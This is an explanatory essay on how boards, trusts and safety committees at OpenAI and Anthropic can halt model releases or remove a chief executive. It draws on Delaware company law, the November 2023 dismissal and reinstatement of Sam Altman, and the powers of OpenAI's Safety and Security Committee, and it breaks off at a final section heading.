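# Internal veto bodies at AI developers: who can halt a release or remove the leadership, and how that power fails

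## What a veto body is and the company law behind it

A veto body is a board, committee, council or trust, inside a company or attached to it, that can stop something the company's executives want to do. At companies that develop advanced AI, the two most important such acts are releasing a new model and keeping the current chief executive in charge. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have each set up veto bodies by rearranging ordinary parts of American company law.

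The word "oversight" covers four different powers, and a body may hold any one of them without the others.

The narrowest power a veto body can have is to block a single act. When that act is deploying a model, the power is called a release veto. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has one. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, says the committee can block anything the operating company does that bears on safety and security. A release veto doesn't remove anyone from their job, so the executives can come back a month later with the same model and a better test report, and the committee has to decide again.

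Dismissal power is the power to remove the chief executive. It is a blunter tool because it can't be used in degrees, and it doesn't settle whether the model is released, since the successor may release it anyway. Appointment power is the power to elect and remove the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has appointment power over most of the board, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* found nothing in the company's prospectus that lets the trust dismiss the chief executive directly.

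A purely advisory council is not strictly a veto body, because executives can proceed against its advice, but it can be hard to tell the two apart from outside. Anthropic's board, for example, has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee's power can't be inferred from its name, because a board may delegate nearly all of its own authority to a committee or only ask it for a report.

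The legal ranking of these powers also doesn't match their practical weight. On the eve of a launch, an engineer with no vote may have run every test for dangerous capabilities and be able to tell the chief executive exactly what went wrong in the last one, while a director with the right to forbid the launch has only a two-page summary from the product team. The engineer is more likely to stop it. In a milder case, an outside examiner may fail a doctoral thesis, but the supervisor who read every draft has had far more say over what is in it.

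### How a company is ruled

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, like most large American companies. In such a corporation, the stockholders elect a board of directors. The board chooses the chief executive, who hires and manages everybody else.

Stockholders can replace the directors, but they do not run the business. Apart from a few fundamental matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter (the company's founding document), they cannot order the company to do anything, including hold back a model. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any director, with or without a reason. Unless the company's own rules require more, a majority of the board's members is enough for a valid meeting, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, then, four directors can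 meet and three of them can dismiss the chief executive.

Directors owe two fiduciary duties, which are legal duties that come with managing something on other people's behalf. Loyalty requires a director to put the interests of the company and its stockholders before her own, and care requires her to inform herself properly before deciding. In return, courts defer to the business judgment of directors who have been loyal and careful, a principle stated in the title of Delaware's own guide, *The Delaware Way*. The Delaware Code also protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, if she reasonably believes the matter is within their competence. This protection is sensible for accounts and contracts but awkward for a veto body, because a director who approves a release based on an honest-looking summary is protected even if the summary left out the worst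 result.

Company law pushes directors to put stockholders first. Only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, as Anthropic pointed out when it announced its trust in 2023, and companies often pay directors in shares as well. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider customers, neighbours or the public only to the extent that doing so serves the stockholders' financial interests. Directors' legal incentives therefore all discourage them from giving up a large profit to benefit outsiders.

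### Three departures from the standard form

OpenAI relies mainly on control by a nonprofit. A nonprofit has no stockholders, so no investor elects its board. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that takes investors' money and builds the models, and it can veto major transactions. Fried and Reiter add that the Foundation has put all but one of its own directors on the company's board, so that board is overseen largely by its own members. They call such people "self-appointed mission guardians" because investors did not choose them and they can put a company's mission above investors' wishes. In their reading, the company's directors must disregard investors altogether on questions of safety and security.

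Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a PBC as a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit that its charter names. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

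The duty is easier to meet than it sounds. A director meets it with any decision that is informed, disinterested and not so foolish that nobody of ordinary sound judgment would approve it, and owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. Directors owe no duty to the public whose benefit the charter names. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and only if they hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At its offering price of $83 a share in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, by the figures in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Going public therefore lowered the threshold from about $22 billion in stock to $2 million, or roughly 24,000 shares. The listing may add commercial pressure, but it also made the duty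 much easier to enforce in court, including for stockholders who think the board is too cautious.

Delaware's courts have only begun to define what the duty to balance interests requires. In July 2026 the state's Court of Chancery ruled on a suit over MPower Financing, a student lender and public benefit corporation (PBC) that had taken rescue finance on terms that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must run a process reasonably designed to get stockholders the best price. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, the court held that this rule cannot bind PBC directors, because the statute requires them to balance stockholders' interests with other interests. It dismissed the suit because the stockholders had challenged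 only the search for better terms and had not alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the other interests. The statute therefore seems to protect both directors who hold back a profitable model and directors who release it after properly considering the risks.

Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public or give them a reason to care. To address this, it created a special class of shares held by a trust.

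A share mainly gives its holder a claim on profits and a vote, and a company's charter can separate these rights. Delaware law lets a charter give one class of stock the right to elect particular directors, and only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing, sets out five classes. Class A, which the public buys, carries one vote a share. Class N, mostly for business partners, ordinarily has no vote, and Class E gives employees a vote on a few limited matters. A single Class F share gives the seven co-founders, through a company they own together, 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust and elects a majority of the board, currently four of seven seats. Classes E, F and T carry no claim on profits. Class A shareholders therefore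 have a claim on profits but, even voting together, cannot outvote the founders or the trust.

The trust is unusual too, because it is a "purpose trust", which serves a stated aim. Most trusts serve named beneficiaries, who can sue a bad trustee. The trust's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough.

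### Formal and effective authority

Charters and statutes grant rights to decide, but someone who holds such a right may not control the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from "real" authority, effective control over the decision. This distinction helps explain the gap between the engineer and the director on the eve of the launch. Here, "effective authority" means real authority together with the ability to make a decision hold when other people try to undo it.

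In their model a boss has the right to decide and a subordinate brings her proposals. The boss learns enough to judge for herself with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. A well-informed boss picks the option she likes best, worth B to her. An uninformed boss approves whatever an informed subordinate puts forward, which is worth αB to her on average, where α (above 0 and at most 1) measures how far the two want the same thing. Leaving out the cost of her own homework, she can expect

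EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose a committee may refuse any release but sees the test results only an hour before launch. For illustration, let its chance of understanding them in that hour be one in ten, the executives' chance be nine in ten, and α be one half. The committee then decides for itself in 10 cases out of 100. In 81 it approves what the executives have chosen, and in the other 9 nobody knows enough to propose anything. Its expected payoff is 0.505B, about half of what it would get by always choosing well. If it instead has two weeks with the results and, say, an eight in ten chance of understanding them, it approves the executives' choice without understanding the results in only 18 cases out of 100, and its payoff rises to 0.89B. Its legal right to refuse is the same in both versions. Aghion and Tirole make this point in a footnote about company directors, who usually have to approve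 the annual report without real scrutiny if they get involved only once the documents arrive.

The boss in this model approves proposals she knows nothing about because an average proposal is better than doing nothing, and Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that this result depends on the payoffs they assume. Those assumptions may not hold for a release that might do great harm. Suppose the committee has not read the results and knows only that one release in twenty is harmful. Whatever the results show, its best policy is to approve every release if the harm is less than nineteen times the gain from a good one, and to refuse every release if the harm is greater.

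Another result in the paper is that when the two sides' aims are far apart, a subordinate whom the boss can overrule does better to withhold what he knows, whereas one who makes the decision himself gains from a well-informed boss. Giving a safety committee a veto may therefore cut off the information that would make the veto useful. A committee that only advises is less of a threat and may be told more. The obvious remedy is a separate right to information. Anthropic's trustees have one, although Morley and colleagues note that the company may withhold some things, including confidential customer information.

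Dismissal power corresponds to a different arrangement in the same theory, in which the subordinate acts without asking and the boss can step in afterwards. Stepping in does harm of its own, so she does it only when the subordinate's actions do more. At OpenAI in November 2023, the harm from stepping in turned out to be very large. The board had complete formal authority to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and did so, but it reversed itself after some 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

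### The reason for having such a body

The usual justification is economic. Customers and suppliers who dislike a company's terms can bargain or walk away, but bystanders cannot avoid the costs it imposes on them, which economists call externalities. Anthropic argued in 2023 that AI may produce unprecedentedly large externalities, up to threats to humanity as a whole, while the laws that restrain other hazardous industries have not yet adapted to AI.

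Most people inside the company gain from releasing models quickly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares, including some options, for each of the seven co-founders, worth about $20 billion apiece at the offering price. Investors also gain, as do staff with equity on a smaller scale. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year, against third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion. Delaying a model by three months is therefore expensive for the company.

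A veto body will not necessarily do better. Members with no money at stake have no financial reason to rush, but they also have none to work hard, and the public they are meant to serve did not choose them. Fried and Reiter accept the common worry that guardians will give in to founders, investors and staff, but they also worry that guardians who answer to nobody may act rashly and damage both the mission and the company. Anthropic expects safety and profit to be compatible most of the time and wants its trust for the extreme cases. That is a reasonable hope, but if it proves right, the trust will get little practice before it is needed.

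Who can override each body must be partly inferred. OpenAI's committee belongs to the Foundation, and a board can ordinarily refill or dissolve its own committees. Fried and Reiter write that a supermajority of stockholders can end Anthropic's trust. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a forum post from shortly before the listing, loops (2026) found no such rule in the charter and supposed that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the later filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust.

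| Body | Power held | Who appoints it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Appointment power; veto over major transactions | Itself | No investor |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Release veto | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation's board |
| OpenAI Group PBC's board | Dismissal power | OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appointment power (four of seven seats) | Sitting trustees | Supermajority of stockholders |
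| Anthropic's board | Dismissal power | Long-Term Benefit Trust; founders and other voting stockholders | Long-Term Benefit Trust, by replacing its directors |

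## Dismissing the chief executive: OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed late the following Tuesday to take him back. The directors kept most of their reasons private at the time. The details came out over the next two and a half years, first in interviews and then in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now has a rival AI company. Several of the people involved testified under oath at the trial in April and May 2026.

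OpenAI had a simpler structure in November 2023 than it has now. Its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 they added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns and was controlled by the nonprofit's board, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese business magazine's retelling of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. The directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, Time notes, and Altman had helped design the structure that way. Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and supplied computing power, but had no seat on the board.

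### Five days

The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman, which gave them exactly the four votes needed for a majority.

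Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race. According to the online book Neuron Makers, Sutskever had texted him the night before to arrange a video call, which Altman took to be routine. He joined shortly after noon and found the four directors waiting. Sutskever told him he was fired and that an announcement was about to go out. In 中国企业家杂志's retelling, Altman asked how he could help.

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no example. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman, who had not been on the call, as chair, and he resigned the same day. Brockman said that he and Altman were "shocked and saddened" (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*).

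McCauley later testified that over the weekend the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. During his removal Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied "Sam this is very bad", according to Newsday. Altman also negotiated with the board about coming back, but the talks broke down on Sunday. By then Murati was working for his return, and the board replaced her as chief executive with Emmett Shear, a former head of Twitch, who became the third person to hold the job in three days.

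Within hours Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group. Microsoft also offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. On Monday OpenAI's staff published an open letter calling on the board to reinstate Altman and resign, and saying they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had told Altman on Friday that he was fired, also signed.

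The two sides settled late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman also rejoined the company, but neither regained his board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a director. Altman also agreed to an outside investigation into the events that led to his dismissal.

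### The directors' reasons and Altman's answers

In her first public explanation, Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the dismissal was meant to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission (reported in Fortune, 2023). She was more specific in May 2024 on a podcast, the TED AI Show, where she said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* quotes this passage and then goes through her claims one at a time. She said, for example, that the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while he was presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

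Evidence from inside the company seems to have moved the board from unease to action. In October 2023, two executives told the directors that they could not trust Altman, as Zeff (2024) reported from the same podcast in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*. Sutskever testified that he had been weighing his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He assembled roughly seventy pages of internal messages, personnel documents and commentary, and sent them to other directors as disappearing messages. The first item on his list of Altman's habits was "Lying". This account of the pages comes from *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, an unofficial summary of an investigation that Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published in The New Yorker in April 2026.

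Murati gave the jury the most specific allegation. In a recorded deposition, she said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a new model to skip the company's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews risky releases (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She also said he told one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts" about whether it could believe its chief executive. She described repeated crises caused by his behaviour and a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

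A more immediate quarrel also arose over an academic paper Toner had co-written in October 2023, which praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot. The Decoder reported that Altman allegedly met directors one at a time to get her off the board and played their statements against each other. If this is right, the directors caught him treating them the way his executives said he treated staff, and they had to consider how many of them would still be on the board by the new year.

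According to the same report, Toner said the board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of safety concerns. These reasons are less distinct than they sound because, as McCauley argued, OpenAI's structure depended on management keeping the board informed. A board that gets most of its information about a model's risks from the chief executive is in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss. If it doesn't believe him, it can hardly supervise safety, even when it has no concerns about a particular model.

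The four accounts agree, but they aren't independent. Murati had taken complaints about Altman to the board, so part of what the directors believed probably came from her. Toner and McCauley lost their seats over the decision and have an interest in defending it. The jury heard some widely repeated lines only in questions from Musk's lawyer, and the judge instructed jurors that lawyers' questions are not facts. Murati's allegation about the safety board is the most credible, because it concerns a single statement that OpenAI's legal department could confirm or deny, and it comes from someone who worked to bring Altman back.

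On the stand, Altman spoke mostly about his intentions. He said that he had not been trying to deceive the board, that he felt bad about what he called "misunderstandings", and that there had been a breakdown of trust and a big difference of opinion, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." He denied having fostered a toxic culture of lying, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Even if all of this is true, the board could still have had a problem, because directors who keep getting wrong information can't do their job, whether or not anyone meant to mislead them.

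### The law firm's review and the court's verdict

Two formal proceedings have since dealt with these events. Neither decided whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, though people sometimes cite each as having cleared him.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review that Altman had accepted, and the firm finished it in March 2024. *Удар від своїх*, an account by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал of executives ousted by supposed allies, reports that WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust. The firm reportedly concluded that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman but had acted in haste and without giving him a chance to respond, and that his conduct did not require his removal. Altman rejoined the board the same month.

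The finding that Altman's conduct "did not require" his dismissal is weak, because a board may dismiss a chief executive without being required to. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as Musk's paid expert, said directors may properly dismiss a chief executive who they judge is not advancing the nonprofit's mission. He added that if Altman did make the false statement about a safety review, the board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe.

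According to The Decoder, Toner and McCauley also complained in The Economist in May 2024 that OpenAI had not explained how WilmerHale reached its conclusion or shared the report inside or outside the company. Taylor and Summers defended the review in a reply in the same magazine. OpenAI has published only a summary, so outsiders can't tell how the lawyers assessed Sutskever's seventy pages.

The trial ended on 18 May 2026. Musk claimed that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. An advisory jury of nine took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, after limitation periods of two to three years had expired. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims on that ground alone, and Musk said he would appeal. The court made no finding on whether Altman had lied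 to his directors, and Musk's claims didn't depend on whether the directors had been right to fire him.

### Was the power empty?

Many people concluded from the five days that the board's power to dismiss Altman was empty, because it had the right to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal hold. Altman has said something close to this. According to California Insider, he remarked in a podcast interview that came up at the trial that the board had "the legal ability to fire me" but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. The conclusion that the power was empty depends on five premises.

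1. The board had the right to dismiss Altman.
2. It used that right, and the dismissal did not hold.
3. The dismissal failed because staff, investors and Microsoft refused to accept it.
4. They would have refused however the board had gone about it.
5. A right to dismiss that other people can always defeat is no power at all.

Nobody seriously disputes that the board had the right. Altman concedes it, and WilmerHale agreed.

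The board itself reversed the dismissal. Under questioning by OpenAI's own lawyer, Altman pointed out that the outgoing board fired him, rehired him and appointed its successor. No court, investor or government overruled the directors. Even after Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were three of the four remaining directors and could have kept refusing to reinstate Altman.

The directors came under heavy pressure to reinstate Altman. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that a lawyer for the company argued that they would breach their duties if OpenAI fell apart, which she called an intimidation tactic. The argument would have had more force at an ordinary company than at a nonprofit with a mission. But it's hard to see how a company without engineers would have served the mission either, particularly if the engineers had resumed the same work under Altman at Microsoft, with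 no nonprofit board above them. The directors gave way because holding out had become worse than taking him back, even by their own standards.

### What the staff stood to lose

Staff, investors and Microsoft did refuse to accept the dismissal, but for different reasons, and it matters which reason did the work.

When an Indian podcaster asked Altman in November 2026 what he had done to make 700 people threaten to resign, he replied that it wasn't one thing or about him in particular, and he credited a group brought together by the same mission, according to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026). Murati, however, testified that she backed his return because she believed OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reported. She and Sutskever can't have signed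 out of confidence in Altman's honesty, and at least some of those who signed were choosing between his return and the company's collapse.

Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI paid them partly in equity, and in November 2023 it was preparing a sale that would let them exchange shares for cash. Outside investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, would buy the shares at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went through in February 2024, after he had returned as chief executive.

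Suppose an engineer expected to sell $1 million of shares, and thought the sale was 90% likely if Altman returned and 30% likely if the board held out. Backing the board would then cost her $600,000 on average, so she would need a very good reason to do it, and the board had given her one sentence of explanation. Signing the letter carried almost no risk for her. She didn't have to resign, and once most of her colleagues had signed, she would stand out more by refusing.

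Equity also gave employees a reason not to follow through on their threat to leave. Anyone who moved to Microsoft would have given up the share sale, unless Microsoft made up the loss. Most of the staff presumably wanted OpenAI intact, with Altman in charge and the sale back on. Microsoft's offer made the threat believable without anyone having to carry it out. The 700 signatures therefore show how many people were willing to threaten to leave, but nobody knows how many would have left.

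The staff could still have been sincere about the mission, since people often believe in a company they partly own, and the two motives are hard to separate from outside. Employees well beyond the sales team had money at stake. Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, whose colleagues had once given him a trophy for standing up to Musk over safety, testified that his holding was worth more than $50 million by 2026. Altman had no equity, which he now calls a mistake because it confused people about his motives. Many of the people demanding his return during those five days therefore had more shares at stake than he did.

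OpenAI's structure had insulated the directors from the profit motive, so they could ignore what investors wanted. But a nonprofit board needs staff to build models, and OpenAI's staff were still fully exposed to that motive.

### What the board could have done differently

The inference depends most on the claim that nothing the board did would have mattered. The directors controlled when they acted, what they said, whom they told beforehand and who took over, all of which bear on that claim.

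The directors' timing was poor, because it put the dismissal in the middle of the share sale. If they had waited until employees had been paid, a worried engineer would have had less to lose. But the buyers would then have paid for shares in a company whose board was secretly planning to remove its chief executive, which might well have led to lawsuits. Altman was also, by the directors' account, already trying to get rid of Toner. The writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), argued that her departure would have given Altman a temporary majority to appoint friendly directors, and that this was why the board had left seats empty for so long. On that view, the four directors had to act before they lost Toner's vote.

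The need for secrecy limited how much the directors could prepare. They told Murati the night before and Microsoft only shortly before the announcement. WilmerHale criticised their haste, and a board should arguably sound out its largest partner before removing the person that partner deals with. Toner defends the secrecy by saying that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had learned of the plan, and the phone calls about a coup make this believable. Still, the board could have spoken to Nadella alone. He might have objected or warned Altman, but the board would have learned what Microsoft would do while it could still change course.

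The board's choice of successor looks like a plain mistake. Murati was the obvious candidate because she knew the company and had herself complained about Altman. But the board doesn't seem to have secured her agreement to defend the decision in public, and within two days she was working for his return. Her replacement, Shear, was an outsider whom few of the staff knew. He also told them that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety, which removed the one explanation that many of them might have respected. An interim chief executive who told the staff on Friday afternoon that they had gone to the board about Altman, and explained why, would have given the staff an alternative to his return or the company's collapse.

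The board's silence is the hardest thing to excuse. Once Altman knew that he was fired, secrecy no longer protected the board from him. The directors still had reasons to be careful, since their sources worked at OpenAI and publicly accusing Altman of lying risked a lawsuit. Yet Murati's allegation about the safety review can be stated in two sentences, and with her consent the board could have told the staff on the first day. Instead, they heard it in sworn testimony two and a half years later. The board could also have suspended Altman and announced an outside investigation, which was roughly what it settled for on Tuesday, after losing nearly all of its bargaining power. A suspension would have given Altman a chance to respond, which WilmerHale later found he had not had, and the board could have asked the staff to wait some weeks before taking a side.

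A better plan might also have failed. Altman's allies would have called a suspension a coup too, and the share sale would still have stalled. But the claim that every plan would have failed rests on one attempt, which the board made without public reasons or a committed successor.

Boards at other companies have removed leaders without being forced to reverse the decision. 24 Канал compares OpenAI's case with Apple's in 1985, when the board backed the chief executive, John Sculley, against the co-founder Steve Jobs and took away Jobs's operating role. Jobs left within months. In 2011 the board of Olympus, a Japanese maker of cameras and medical equipment, removed Michael Woodford about two weeks after he became chief executive. He had been asking about suspicious payments, including a fee of about $687 million to advisers on a takeover. Investigators later confirmed that the company had hidden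 losses for years, but Woodford still didn't get his job back, which shows that a dismissal can last even when it is wrong. Neither board faced a rival employer ready to hire the whole staff at once.

The directors' right to dismiss Altman gave them some power even though others could defeat it, because they used it to extract terms. Altman returned without his board seat for almost four months, he had to submit to an investigation, and one of the four directors who had voted against him stayed. These terms fell far short of the board's aim of replacing him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of those who had left. The board discovered the consequences of using its right only after it had acted.

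### Structure, execution or a bad decision

People who call the episode a failure disagree about what failed.

One view is that the structure failed. Altman's remark about the board's legal ability supports this view, as does an article in The Economist by Toner and McCauley, who were on the other side of the dispute. In the passage that Time quotes, they argued that self-regulation without external oversight will prove unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives, and that governments must therefore play an active role. They and Altman agree that the board's right to dismiss him was not enough, though they are unlikely to agree on why it was needed.

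Another view is that the board's power to remove the chief executive was sound but inexperienced people used it badly. The blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI #12* that the directors botched the firing tactically and that this should not distract from what Altman had done. But the board's structure caused some of the bad execution. A board that relies on the chief executive for its information, has empty seats it can't agree to fill and fears losing a vote at any moment will tend to act in secret and in a hurry. This explains the timing and much of the lack of preparation, but not the silence after Friday or the appointment of an interim chief executive who wouldn't defend the decision.

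A defender of Altman can argue instead that the dismissal was unjustified and that the staff corrected it, which fits Fried and Reiter's worry about rash guardians. This view was easier to hold in 2024, when WilmerHale's conclusions were public but most of the directors' evidence wasn't, than after Murati and McCauley had testified. The revolt is also weak support for it, because the staff didn't know the board's reasons when they signed and so couldn't have been judging them.

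The evidence suggests that the dismissal failed because of both structural problems and poor execution. The staff's equity and Microsoft's offer would have made any dismissal of Altman damaging, and the board's silence made this one far more damaging than it had to be. Whether he deserved to be dismissed remains open, though the sworn testimony has strengthened the directors' case.

Toner said on The Verge's podcast Decoder in November 2026 that she would "of course" vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). She also said that we are in trouble if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, so she favours different structures and a say for more people. By that standard, successfully dismissing Altman would not have been enough,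 because his successor would have needed the same trust.

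## Blocking a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Murati said Altman had falsely told her that a model could skip review by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that checked new models for major risks before public release. In June 2024, The New York Times reported an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He had heard that Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch when it found out. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later conceded that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed this beforehand. Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but Microsoft's correction supports his claim that the test lacked prior approval.

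Nobody had to overrule the board to run that test. A review body can only stop launches that someone brings to it, and this is still a problem for the Safety and Security Committee, which holds OpenAI's release veto today. Its members are directors rather than staff, so they have more authority but are further from the work.

### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, as the company was starting to train its next major model. At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to it: Taylor (the chair), D'Angelo, Altman, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five senior employees joined them, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment science. Six of the nine original members, including Altman, therefore worked for the company whose launches they were advising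 on, and Altman would also receive the committee's advice as a director.

The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes and recommended, among other things, making the oversight independent. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced the new version that September, with four directors from outside the company. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Altman and the employees left the committee. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command and had joined in June.

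The committee could now delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. But OpenAI gave it this authority "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether its four members could delay a model by themselves or needed the votes of a board that included Altman.

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to let OpenAI restructure into its current nonprofit and public benefit corporation, and they made Kolter's oversight a key part of the deal. Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. This slightly understates their effect, because OpenAI's board had granted those powers and could have withdrawn them without asking anyone. The board has now promised them to the two attorneys general, with whom the company's leaders must meet regularly.

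### What the 2025 agreements provide

The promises are in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of lawyers and policy advocates who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, counts twenty concessions in them. The table lists the ones that matter most for the committee and what OpenAI has not yet published about each.

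| Subject | What the agreements provide | What OpenAI has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Oversight of safety and security processes in developing and deploying models | The board resolution that sets out the committee's authority |
| Approval | A contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security | The contract, and which actions it covers |
| Mitigations | Power to require measures against a risk, up to halting a release | When and why the committee has used this power |
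| Directors' duty | The company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security | Where "safety and security" ends |
| Support | The company supplies the nonprofit with staff and resources free of charge | The support agreement, and what the committee gets under it |

The committee's chair may sit only on the nonprofit's board. He can attend every company board meeting as an observer and has access to the information the board receives about safety decisions.

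The directors' duty departs furthest from ordinary company law. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance several interests, but on safety and security OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. If releasing a model this quarter would earn an extra billion dollars, a director may not count that money in favor of the release, though she may still consider other reasons to hurry, such as patients whom a better model might help sooner or the chance that a less careful rival will get there first.

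The mission itself doesn't demand caution either. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*, an article by a scholar of nonprofit accountability, points out that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 omitted an earlier promise to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". A director who sincerely believes that fast releases are good for humanity can vote for them without breaching her duty.

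The committee's power also depends heavily on what counts as a safety and security question. Kolter told O'Brien that his remit ranged from bioweapons to the effect of chatbots on users' mental health. But if the company disagreed with him, the wording of the contract would matter more than the chair's reading of it. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee had any say in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

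The published descriptions also don't make clear whether a release must wait for the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects in time. The phrase "approval right" suggests that releases need approval, but Kolter told O'Brien that his committee could "request delays", which sounds more like a right to object. The unpublished contract presumably settles the question.

### How a release decision reaches the committee

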